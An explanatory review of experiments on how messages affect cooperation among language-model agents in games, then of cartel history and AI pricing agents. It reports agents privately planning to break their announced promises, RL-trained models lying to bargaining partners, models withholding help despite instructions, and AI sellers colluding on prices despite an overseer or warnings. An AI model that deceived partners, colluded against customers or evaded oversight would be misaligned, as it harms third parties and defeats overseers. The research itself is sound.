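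Lorè and colleagues mainly measured switching, which is how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. Messages reduced it from 63.8 to 18.9 per cent on average. The researchers compared 96 combinations of model, game and background story. Messages significantly reduced switching in 71 of them and increased it in five, all with stories about social life or teams. Mutual cooperation rose in every game:

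| Game | Both cooperated, no messages | Both cooperated, messages | Payoff per round, no messages | Payoff per round, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 42% | 72% | 2.34 | 2.74 |
| Chicken | 48% | 75% | 2.25 | 2.81 |
| Stag Hunt | 56% | 83% | 3.38 | 4.37 |
| Harmony | 58% | 83% | 3.40 | 4.43 |

The gain in Harmony is nearly as large as the gain in the Prisoner's Dilemma, although Harmony has no problem for communication to solve. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from correcting a flaw in how the models play when they can't communicate. Without messages, 91.5 per cent of Qwen players and 83.2 per cent of Granite players changed their action after every round. In Harmony, both Qwen players did so in 591 of 600 games, mostly in step with each other, and this lost them points.

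Falcon and Gemma had this habit to a lesser degree, and messages had less effect on their cooperation. Their cooperation rates rose by 9 and 11 percentage points in the Prisoner's Dilemma and hardly changed in the Stag Hunt, where both already hunted stag more than 85 per cent of the time. This Stag Hunt was also an easy one, because hunting stag is the better choice whenever the partner is more than 1/3 likely to do the same.

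To test the wording, Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded decisions and changed only the latest text in the prompt. For each version they read off the probability p that the model would choose the cooperative action, and calculated how often independent choices in consecutive rounds would differ:

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂.

If p is 0.9 in both rounds, for example, the choices differ 18 per cent of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each text lowered this figure by, compared with no text. The irrelevant text consisted of remarks such as "The sky is blue."

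| Latest text in the prompt | Qwen | Falcon | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner's real message | 12.9 | 4.4 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Irrelevant text | 7.4 | 4.8 | −0.6 | 2.4 |
| Irrelevant text, labelled as the partner's message | −8.2 | −0.5 | −6.4 | −10.9 |

For Falcon, a real message steadied play no more than an irrelevant remark about the sky. For Qwen, irrelevant text had more than half the effect of a real message, but the same text made play less steady when it appeared as the partner's message. So Qwen does respond to the content of its partner's messages. Granite's results are harder to explain. Messages cut its switching by 73.5 percentage points in actual play, yet the latest message alone had almost no effect. The effect probably builds up over the conversation.

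The partner's record changed how the models responded to a message. In another replay, the researchers paired the partner's last move with a sentence about either mutual benefit or self-interest. Compared with the sentence about mutual benefit, the one about self-interest raised Gemma's expected switching by 12 points after the partner cooperated and lowered it by 24 points after the partner defected.

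Lorè and colleagues also searched the internal activity of Qwen and Falcon for a pattern that distinguishes friendly messages from selfish ones. When they deleted this pattern from one of Qwen's later layers during the Prisoner's Dilemma, switching rose from 6 to 70 per cent. They did not run the same test with a random pattern, so disrupting the layer in any way might have caused some of the rise.

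Other models respond differently to communication, and sometimes cooperate less. In *When Numbers Start Talking*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3 to be either cooperative or selfish, then paired each model with itself in the same four kinds of game. Some pairs wrote to each other in English, some could send only ten numbers, some saw random numbers inserted by the researchers, and some could not communicate.

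In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, talking in English made selfish GPT-4o agents more cooperative. Selfish Claude Haiku agents cooperated 2 per cent of the time after talking in English and 53 per cent after exchanging decimal numbers. In the Stag Hunt, pairs of DeepSeek agents with one selfish member cooperated 37 per cent of the time with English and more than 81 per cent under every other condition. Over ten rounds, Claude Haiku agents ended up more cooperative with any messages than with none, and random numbers supplied by the researchers tended to help more than real messages did. Researchers who compared only English with silence would have attributed that gain to communication.

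Buscemi and colleagues then used a version of the positive-listening test to check whether a player's action depended on the numbers it received. In one-shot games, random numbers generated by the researchers had no significant effect in any of 53 tests. Numbers that a model had sent as a message had a significant effect in 21 of 60 tests, and numbers from a model told only to make up random ones had a significant effect in 23 of 57. The receivers were reacting to something in the models' numbers, whether or not the sender had meant anything by them.

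### Breaking an assigned promise

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep their word, which cooperation rates do not reveal. The tests used nine models and six games for groups of three to five players. Every player first publicly announces an action, as cheap talk, and then privately chooses what to do.

Three of the games offer two actions. In the Diner's Dilemma, friends who split the bill each order a cheap or an expensive dish. In the El Farol Bar game, each person goes out or stays in, and the bar is fun only if fewer than half go. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, somebody must take a loss or everyone suffers a larger one. In the other three games, each player chooses a number from 0 to 5: how many fish to take from a shared lake, how many tokens to put in a common pot, or how much effort to put into a project whose reward depends on the lowest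 effort in the group.

The Diner's Dilemma is a group Prisoner's Dilemma, here with five diners who split the bill equally. The cheap dish gives 5 points of enjoyment and adds 2 to the bill, while the expensive one gives 10 and adds 8. Each diner gets 3 points if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. A diner who is the only one to order the expensive dish gets 10 − 16/5 = 6.8.

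Shi and colleagues examined every possible combination of announcements and sorted each broken promise by its consequences, assuming the other players did as they had announced. The last column shows how often models broke a promise in each way when the game allowed it.

| Type of deviation | Effect on own payoff | Effect on the group | How often models took the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | Raises it | Does no harm | 72.9% |
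| Selfish | Raises it | Harms it | 38.4% |
| Altruistic | Does not raise it | Helps it | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | Does not raise it | Does not help it | 19.3% |

Going to a half-empty bar after announcing a night at home is a win-win deviation. Ordering the expensive dish after announcing the cheap one is selfish. The label "sabotaging" can mislead. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a player who breaks a promise to volunteer may be gambling that somebody else will, but the deviation counts as sabotage if nobody else had announced that they would volunteer.

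On average, the models broke their promises in 56.6 per cent of scenarios. Group size made little difference, but the models differed:

| Model | Promises broken |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.4% |

A player that ignored its own announcement and looked only at what the others announced would break its promise half the time in games with two actions and five times in six in games with six actions, because the scenarios cover every announcement. If each game counts equally, that makes two thirds overall. GPT-5-mini broke its promises at this rate, 66.7 per cent, at every group size, and the average model's rate was only ten points lower. Most of these models seem to have given their promises little weight.

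The models did not make these promises themselves, however. Shi and colleagues wrote the announcements and told each model in its prompt that it had publicly made one. This gave every model the same scenarios, but it also included many promises that no sensible player would make, such as promising to go to a bar that everyone else had said they would visit. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own as well, but this is doubtful. Ready-made promises had little effect in Charness and Dufwenberg's partnership game, and a line in a prompt may likewise bind a model less than its own words would.

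GPT-5.1 graded the models' explanations for 20,428 broken promises on a five-point scale, from no mention of the announcement to open strategic reasoning about deceiving others. For most models, most explanations scored at the low end. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models pursued payoffs without reflection and seldom set out to deceive. But the prompt required only an action and brief reasoning, so a model could easily have noticed the broken promise without mentioning it.

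### Promises the models made themselves

A follow-up experiment in *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the models choose what to announce. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, the agents wrote a private plan, made their announcements in turn, and then acted. Afterwards they saw what everyone had done and rated how much they trusted each of the others.

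Each model's honesty varied from game to game. In groups where every player was the same model, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7 per cent of its promises in the Diner's Dilemma and 15.3 per cent in the effort game. Claude broke none in the effort game and 61.9 per cent in the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2 per cent in the fishing game to 98.6 per cent in the bar game.

In the settings where promise-breaking was most common, agents had planned more than 90 per cent of their broken promises, writing privately that they would announce one action and take another. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, with only 4.5 per cent planned. The instructions may have encouraged such plans, because they told each agent to maximise its own outcome and asked separately what it would do and what it would say.

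Agents sometimes broke a promise by cooperating rather than by exploiting others. Llama agents in the Diner's Dilemma broke 98.4 per cent of their promises by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one. They earned 2.99 points each, almost the maximum for full cooperation. GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive dish every time and earned 2 points each.

Some agents became more honest over time. In the common-pot game, GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their promises in the first round and fewer than one in ten by the end. But honesty did not always lead to cooperation. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played the Diner's Dilemma together, both began by promising to order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were truthfully announcing that they would order the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs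 stayed at 2. Ordering the cheap dish is strictly dominated, so once nobody believed the false promises, the agents had nothing to gain by lying or cooperating.

Llama did worse when it was mixed with the other models. A single Llama agent that announced first at a table with four GPT-5.2 agents averaged 0.82 points, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 and they averaged 2.62. A lone diner who orders the cheap dish gets −1.8 while the others get 3.2. The averages are therefore consistent with the majority always ordering the expensive dish and Llama ordering the cheap one in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT-5.2 and 52 per cent with Claude. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments, whereas the other two models treated them as cheap talk.

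Llama did not learn to protect itself from false promises, and the gap lasted for all ten rounds. Llama did worse when it announced last, because it then received more false promises before choosing. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, where a player gains less when others trust its false promises.

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Madmoun and Lahlou had models play a series of short games, most of which rewarded defection, before the ten-round public goods game with the 1.6 multiplier. After each short game, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a strategic lesson from the record, and the researchers added it to later prompts. Agents with these lessons averaged 153.6 tokens, compared with 211.7 for agents that had played no earlier games. Agents that had played the same series but received bland advice instead of the lessons averaged 251.1. In the lessons, Claude warned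 that others would defect, and Madmoun and Lahlou found this pessimism in 62 per cent of the agents' explanations, against fewer than 5 per cent with the bland advice. The lessons were sound for short games, but the agents applied them to a longer one, in which cooperation could benefit them.

### Training models to bargain for themselves

Further training can eliminate a model's cooperative habits. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train several open models in games where both players wanted the same goods.

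One of these games, Trust-and-Split, includes a conversation. In each round, two players draw different hands from rock, paper and scissors, and each sees only its own. They split ten coins, each worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message, then both claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, each player gets a share proportional to its claim. The players see each other's hands and claims before the next round.

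If both players always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, or 27.5 on average. If they report their hands honestly and leave all the coins to whoever values them more, one gets 100 points and the other gets nothing. Each player has the winning hand about half the time, so each averages 50. But in a single round, claiming everything is always the better choice, so the cooperative plan depends on how the players treat each other in later rounds.

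Every model tested learned to act greedily when trained with ordinary rewards. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the models started out partly cooperative and gradually shifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Telling the truth didn't lower their rewards, because no player's claim depended on it.

Piche and colleagues then tried Advantage Alignment, a training method that takes the partner's gains into account. An advantage is the amount by which an action turned out better than expected. Ordinary training reinforces an action in round t in proportion to the agent's own advantage A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

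A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k),

where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, the sum runs over earlier rounds k, γ gives recent rounds more weight, and β sets the strength of the effect. If the agent has lately done better than expected, the sum is positive, and training reinforces actions that also help the partner. If it has done worse, training reinforces actions that hurt the partner. The rule thus builds in a tendency to reciprocate.

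The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split for models based on Qwen 2.5 7B. The generous agents learned from the sum of both players' rewards.

| First player | Second player | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ordinary training | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous | Generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous | Ordinary training | 17.5 | 50.6 |
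| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Ordinary training | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

As in the earlier bargaining experiment by Cao and colleagues, generous agents did well with each other but badly against a selfish agent. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against selfish agents. A new learner trained against them found that cooperating was its best response.

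With this method, the agents still ended up greedy in two of the eight training runs, and training broke down when Piche and colleagues tried the same settings on a different model, Olmo 3. Each agent also needs to know its partner's advantages during training, which competing firms would be unlikely to share. The researchers did not run Trust-and-Split without messages, so it is unclear how much the conversation contributed.

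Messages clearly mattered in another of their tests, in which a small model trained against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to think only briefly. The small model sometimes said that scissors beat rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and asked its opponent to claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this, and its reward fell as the small model's rose.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found the same connection between reward and dishonesty in text-based bargaining. Training either side for its own payoff made it a tougher and less honest bargainer, though nothing in the reward favoured lying. When both sides trained together, they lost much of the value they could have shared.

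Training with reward can make language models negotiate more firmly while staying polite. Before training, the small models in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) tended to respond to a bad proposal by moving towards it. They learned to turn down such proposals, explain why, and offer alternatives, often while politely calling their own terms final or non-negotiable.

### Problems that talk leaves in place

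Delayed information can undermine cooperation even between agents inclined to reciprocate. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), pairs of GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4 agents played a continuous Prisoner's Dilemma for 60 seconds and could change their action every second. They exchanged no messages, and each move took up to 20 seconds to take effect and reach the other player.

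Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell at delays of 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20 seconds. A short delay postpones retaliation, which makes defecting more tempting. One agent defected, saw no immediate response, took this as a sign that its partner was patient, and defected again. Nishimoto and colleagues suggest that longer delays interrupt the chain of retaliation, leading to fewer rounds of mutual exploitation.

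The recovery may be partly because the game was short. With a 20-second delay, a defection takes 20 seconds to reach the partner and the reply takes another 20 to come back, which leaves time for little more than one exchange. The researchers also gave every agent the same personality, highly agreeable and quick to forgive.

Agents may also fail to help each other when they lose nothing by helping. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) distributed 100 pieces of information among ten copies of a model. To finish a task, an agent needed four pieces, most of which other agents held. Agents lost nothing by sending requests or replies, they kept any piece they sent, and a public list showed who held what. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

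A simple program that asked for everything it needed and answered every request finished 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 finished 17 per cent as many, and the weaker o3-mini finished 50 per cent as many. Across eight models, general ability did not predict how many tasks a model finished.

Yadav and colleagues separated unwillingness from incompetence by automating half of the exchange. In one version, the system sent out every useful request, so the models only had to reply. In the other, the system answered every request truthfully, so they only had to ask for what they needed and submit their tasks. The figures are shares of the program's score:

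| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The two o3 models and GPT-5-mini could do the work but did not share the information they had. GPT-4.1-mini struggled with both the work and the sharing. Step-by-step instructions roughly doubled the output of models that lacked competence, and a small bonus for sharing helped those that did not share.

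However, o3-mini's results are odd. It answered about 95 per cent of requests in ordinary play but did far worse when the system made the requests. A model simply unwilling to share would have held back in both cases. The automated requests may have been so numerous that o3-mini treated them differently.

Game theory neither predicts these failures nor rules them out. Replying doesn't change an agent's own payoff, so a selfish agent has no reason to prefer replying or staying silent. Only the instruction to help the group favours replying, and some models did not act on it.

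Even agents that want the same result may discuss a problem without any of them taking charge of it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. Catching that many cases would cost more than $1,400 per patient, so the agents had to decide which goal mattered more.

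Teams caught fewer cases than single agents, by 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and by 36 for Claude Opus 4.7. A shared group chat narrowed the gap somewhat for these two models. Across all models, the chat raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 12.5 percentage points, about half of the gap, but this gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gaps were smaller, and neither chat nor review reliably closed them.

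Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility. Each programmer looked after its own part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to notice that it would miss patients, or to fix the fault if they did. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but explained the results of the news task less well.

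The most reliable remedy combined a safety specification written by the manager with a safety lead, a programmer who was responsible for the whole system and could change any file. This brought the teams' sepsis programs back to the level of a single agent's. Programmers could already report problems in the group chat, but only the safety lead had both the duty to look for them and the authority to fix them in someone else's code.

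## Cartels and AI sellers: communication that helps the talkers and harms others

The payoffs in a game include only the players' gains and losses. If two firms in a Prisoner's Dilemma both keep their prices high, this counts as mutual cooperation, although their customers pay more. Economists call this kind of cooperation collusion, and a cartel is a group of firms that collude by explicit agreement. Outside the laboratory, cartels are the best-documented case of self-interested parties using talk to sustain cooperation.

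### What cartels talked about

American sugar refiners ran a cartel called the Sugar Institute from 1927 to 1936 and left detailed notes on its weekly meetings. *Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) uses these notes to study what the refiners discussed. The refiners agreed to follow the same business practices, so that price cuts would be easier to spot, but they did not agree on prices or output. At the meetings they interpreted this agreement and adapted it to new situations, planned steps that would benefit them all, kept innocent actions from being mistaken for cheating, and worked out whether anyone had cheated.

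*Cartel bargaining and monitoring* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) studied 41 international cartels that the European Commission fined for fixing prices or dividing markets in the 1990s and 2000s. Top executives usually made the initial deal and met two or three times a year to revise it. Lower-level managers often met about twice as frequently, mainly to check that firms were keeping to the deal. At their meetings, the makers of vitamin D3 disclosed their recent sales, then estimated the size of the market, divided it among themselves and set minimum prices.

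Most of these cartels regularly exchanged sales figures, some every month. Awaya and Krishna's theorem shows why comparing such reports can help firms collude even when each could secretly cut its prices.

Outsiders could check the figures in some cartels, so those figures were not just cheap talk. Danish makers of heating pipes had auditors certify their sales and then exchanged the certificates. The organic peroxides cartel used a Swiss company, AC Treuhand, to collect sales data and settle disputes, and the Commission fined that company too. The auditors and AC Treuhand did part of a mediator's job, but they could also check what firms told them.

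Firms have reason to want such checks. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) analyses firms that compete on price and know only their own costs. Each wants to report high costs, because its rivals would then expect it to charge more and would raise their own prices. Low-cost firms gain the most from this, so no firm's report is informative, even with a mediator.

### Cheating without price wars

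In theory, firms that can see each other's actions should neither cheat nor start price wars. If they have only unreliable evidence of those actions, they must sometimes start a price war after bad sales, even though nobody cheated.

The records fit neither prediction well. *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) cites Genesove and Mullin's finding that sugar refiners often cheated but that this rarely led to punishment. In 1981, the makers of sorbates, a type of food preservative, thought the German firm Hoechst was selling more than its share. They responded by bringing their autumn meeting forward rather than cutting prices.

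Some cartels also used compensation. In 1996, executives in a cartel for monochloroacetic acid, an industrial chemical, discussed whether any firm was owed reparations. Such compensation resembles the punishments that survive renegotiation in theory, because a firm owed compensation wants to collect it.

Talk therefore seems to have replaced many punishments and better targeted the remaining threat of punishment, because firms could more easily tell cheating from a bad month. That threat still mattered. Levenstein and Suslow describe firms that started price wars to demand a larger share, and they think cartels could almost certainly have retaliated quickly when reports revealed cheating.

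Levenstein and Suslow found less support for a warning they draw from Compte's theory, that frequent information may help cheats as well as those watching for them. A firm that quickly learns how its secret discounts affect the market can adjust them to avoid suspicion. But they found no sign that cartels worried about this, and many chose to report more often.

Some firms needed very little talk to collude. In the 1950s, American makers of electrical equipment used the phases of the moon to decide whose turn it was to win orders for small components. The moon served as a public signal, like the coin in Chicken. A single order for turbine generators could be worth a year's sales, so this method did not work for them and the firms had to discuss each order.

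These records show how talk and collusion occurred together, but not what the same firms would have charged without talking. Levenstein and Suslow accept that their evidence does not prove that talk is necessary or sufficient for collusion. The records also cover only firms that chose to form a cartel and were caught and prosecuted. Undetected cartels may behave differently, and firms that can keep prices high without talking have less reason to form a cartel.

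### Sellers in the laboratory

Fonseca and Normann compared how sellers set prices with and without communication. They had 168 students act as sellers in groups that stayed together throughout. In each round, every seller chose a price from 0 to 100. The seller with the lowest price served all 300 simulated buyers at no cost, and tied sellers split the sales. In the main sessions, groups first played 29 rounds without talking, then 24 rounds in which they could chat for a minute before setting prices.

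| Sellers in the group | Average selling price, no talk | Average selling price, talk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 |

Prices rose in all 24 groups. In the groups of four, the buyers together paid about 22,600 more per round (300 × 75.3), and all of it went to the sellers.

Standard theory predicts no such effect, because the sellers saw every price after each round. If n sellers share the market, each gets 1/n of the profit in every round. A seller who undercuts the others gets almost the whole profit once and nothing afterwards. Colluding is therefore an equilibrium if

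1/(n(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, which means δ ≥ (n − 1)/n.

From round 21 on, the chance of another round was 5/6. By this formula, that was high enough for groups of two, four and six to sustain collusion with or without talk, but not for groups of eight. In practice, four sellers almost never colluded until they could talk, so talk helped them reach an equilibrium that already existed. Eight sellers also kept prices high when they talked, which the theory does not explain.

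Prices stayed high after the talking stopped. Fonseca and Normann let six other groups of four talk at first, then stopped them from talking. Their prices averaged 89.0 while they could talk and 67.0 afterwards, though they drifted down. Groups that could never talk averaged 5.7 in the second half. If real cartels behave like this, a court that compares prices before and after a cartel breaks up will underestimate how much customers lost.

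Sellers in the experiment also often talked instead of punishing. In 19 cases, someone charged 99 after everyone had charged 100, and in eight of these the price did not fall further in the next round. One cheat apologised and offered to charge 100 next time while the partner charged 99. But one group of eight forgave too much. Its sellers threatened a price war after repeated cheating, yet kept agreeing to try again. By the time two of them carried out the threat, it was too late to restore the agreement, and the price averaged 38.4 for the remaining seven rounds.

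Talking increased collusion most in groups of four, because pairs already colluded fairly well without it and larger groups struggled even with it. This may explain why cartel records show no simple link between the number of firms and the likelihood of a cartel. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran similar comparisons in markets where sellers chose quantities, and again found that, without talking, two firms colluded more easily than larger groups did.

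*Communication And Market Sharing* (Freitag, Roux and Thoni, 2020) reports a market experiment in which exchanging hard information, which others can verify, raised prices only slightly, while exchanging soft information raised them substantially. This suggests that the sales data cartels spent much of their effort collecting may achieve little without promises. *Choosing between explicit cartel formation and tacit collusion* reports that sellers who faced sanctions talked less explicitly about fixing prices, and that prices were lower when talk was less explicit.

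### AI sellers that send no messages

Pricing programs can reach high prices without exchanging messages, so high prices among AI sellers that talk do not show that the talk caused them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, simulated a market with two sellers and scored prices from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. Simple Q-learners scored 0.73.

Tran and Yu tested whether the threat of punishment kept prices up by copying the running market and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round. The other Q-learner responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first seller lost money. A seller maximizing only its current profit would have matched less than half of the cut. The Q-learners had therefore learned to punish without talking, as theory allows when sellers see each other's prices.

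Of nine prompted language models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival's price cut. Others charged high prices for reasons unrelated to their rival. Multiplying all money amounts by ten, which should make no difference, lowered the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 1.86 to 0.98. Most of the models that wrote about price wars in their notes never started one, so what an AI seller writes about punishment is poor evidence of what it will do.

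Models from different developers may collude less. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) tested 11 combinations of four models without communication, running 20 simulations of 200 rounds for each. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Of the three collusive models, the one that kept prices highest earned the least, because the others undercut it by a few cents and it responded to new undercutting only about one time in five.

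### AI sellers with a channel

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers, all language models, trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The researchers ran ten sessions with a channel that let every seller send the others one message per round, and ten without it. Nothing in the prompt suggested using the channel to collude. They then tested two kinds of pressure on sellers that could talk: an overseer who read the messages and could restrict them, and a note from the chief executive threatening to shut down sellers that did not keep their profit margins up.

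| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No channel | $87.71 | $613 |
| Channel | $90.52 | $451 |
| Channel and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Channel and executive's note | $96.26 | $378 |
| Channel, overseer and note | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could talk asked for higher and increasingly similar prices, but they earned less in total. Dividing total profit by the average margin over $80 suggests they made roughly 43 of a possible 150 trades per session, compared with 79 when they couldn't talk. Each missed trade wasted $20 of possible gains, so talk may have hurt both sides of the market. This is uncertain, because the ranges of plausible values for both price and profit overlap between sessions with and without talk. Agrawal and colleagues also treat $90 as the competitive price, although any price between $80 and $100 would let all ten agents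 trade.

The overseer had little effect on prices once the prompt included the executive's note. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise found that warning agents against collusion often did not prevent it.

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes simulations in which three to eight AI agents with identical costs competed on price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When they had no direct channel, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls both cases collusion but gives no price levels. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price under full competition, so matching prices alone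 do not prove collusion.

### What is known about real markets

All the evidence above on AI sellers comes from simulations. There is no publicly documented case of AI sellers in a real market colluding by sending each other messages. Some critics therefore suspect that AI agents collude only because the experiments are simplified. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) discusses this objection.

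American enforcers have focused on pricing software that competitors share. Mondaq's *Old Crime, New Code* summarises a speech in which Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department argued that firms may be fixing prices if they knowingly feed confidential data into a system that uses it to set their competitors' prices. Such a system works much like the mediator in a communication equilibrium. The department's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents, lets the company train its model on competitors' combined lease data only if the data are at least 12 months old and no more local than state level.

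Outside simulated markets, AI agents have coordinated through messages. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts written by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and used a wiki to share answers to their tasks. These agents were not selling anything, and investigators could find the posts because they were public.

Glad expects software to make collusion easier to detect, because it leaves logs and timestamps. PYMNTS's *When Two AI Agents Talk* describes the opposite risk, that agents bargaining for their owners could reach cartel-like outcomes through private exchanges that nobody records and people may not be able to read. If so, we can learn little about how often AI sellers collude from the lack of documented cases, just as we can learn little about undetected cartels from the records of convicted ones.
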